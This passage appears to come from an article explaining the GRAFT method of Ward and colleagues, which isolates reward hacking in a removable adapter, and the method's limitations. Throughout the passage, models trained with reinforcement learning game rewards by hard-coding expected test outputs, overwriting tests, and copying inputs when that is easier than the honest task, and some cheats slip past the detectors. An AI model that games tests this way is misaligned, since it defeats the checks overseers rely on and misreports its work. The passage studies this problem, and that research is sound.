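The last two explanations both require the forget adapter to learn something broader than the cheats it was shown, and one further result suggests that it can. The researchers gave the *Countdown-Code* model a set of LeetCode problems with editable tests. With both adapters on, it cheated in 39.6% of answers, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly cheated by hard-coding the expected results, which it could not have learned from the puzzles because they have no hidden tests. Deleting the forget adapter brought the rate down to 9.9%. But the effect was fragile. In four of five versions with a less familiar prompt,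 cheating stayed within about two percentage points of the starting model's rate even with the adapter on.

### Where GRAFT fails

Unflagged rollouts update both adapters, so some of what the model learns about solving the task honestly ends up in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is removed. In the toy tasks, GRAFT often led to worse performance on the intended task than a penalty did, but it prevented the switch to undetectable cheats that both penalties and ordinary filtering produced.

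The loss is much worse when the model stops trying to do the task. In one toy task, the model was supposed to sort a list of numbers but also earned reward for copying it unsorted. Copying earned nothing on the half of the prompts that specified an output format. When Ward and colleagues removed that instruction, the model stopped telling the two kinds of prompt apart and copied the list every time. No rollout contained a sorted list, so the retain adapter had nothing to learn. A penalty did slightly better because it reduced the reward for copying. GRAFT leaves that reward intact, which is a serious drawback when cheating is much easier than honest work.

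GRAFT depended on the anchor environment more in some tasks than in others. On *Countdown-Code*, leaving it out lowered the solve rate from 79.2% to 77.8%, which is within the noise. In the toy tasks, performance without anchors fell almost to zero in two cases and below the untrained model in a third. A developer may not have a similar task known to be free of loopholes. For the toy tasks, the researchers couldn't find a good one and used the original task instead, with a penalty on flagged rollouts. A fifth of the rollouts in those runs therefore trained the retain adapter against the detector, which is the pressure GRAFT is meant to avoid.

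Whether the forget adapter covers the missed cheats also depends on which cheats the detector catches. In a toy task about adding numbers, GRAFT worked with the original detector, but when Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable cheats, the final model cheated about 60% of the time. The same swap made little difference on two other tasks. Ward and colleagues don't offer a way to predict when the swap will matter, and a developer can't measure cheating that the detector misses.

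The evidence so far comes from small experiments. The reinforcement learning runs used models of at most 8 billion parameters on single-response tasks, with eight seeds for GRAFT and three for the alternatives on *Countdown-Code*. All the detectors in those runs were simple rules rather than models acting as judges. The supervised experiment used a larger model, but its missed cheats were a random sample, which is easier to handle than consistently missing the same kind of cheat.

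They also didn't train on the run_tests() loophole, where cheating emerged in four of ten runs despite a perfect mask. That cheating came from correct answers that also overwrote the tests. Under GRAFT, those answers would update both adapters, so the retain adapter could learn to overwrite tests in the same way. Routing would help only if the forget adapter, which is trained on the full cheats, learned most of this behaviour instead.
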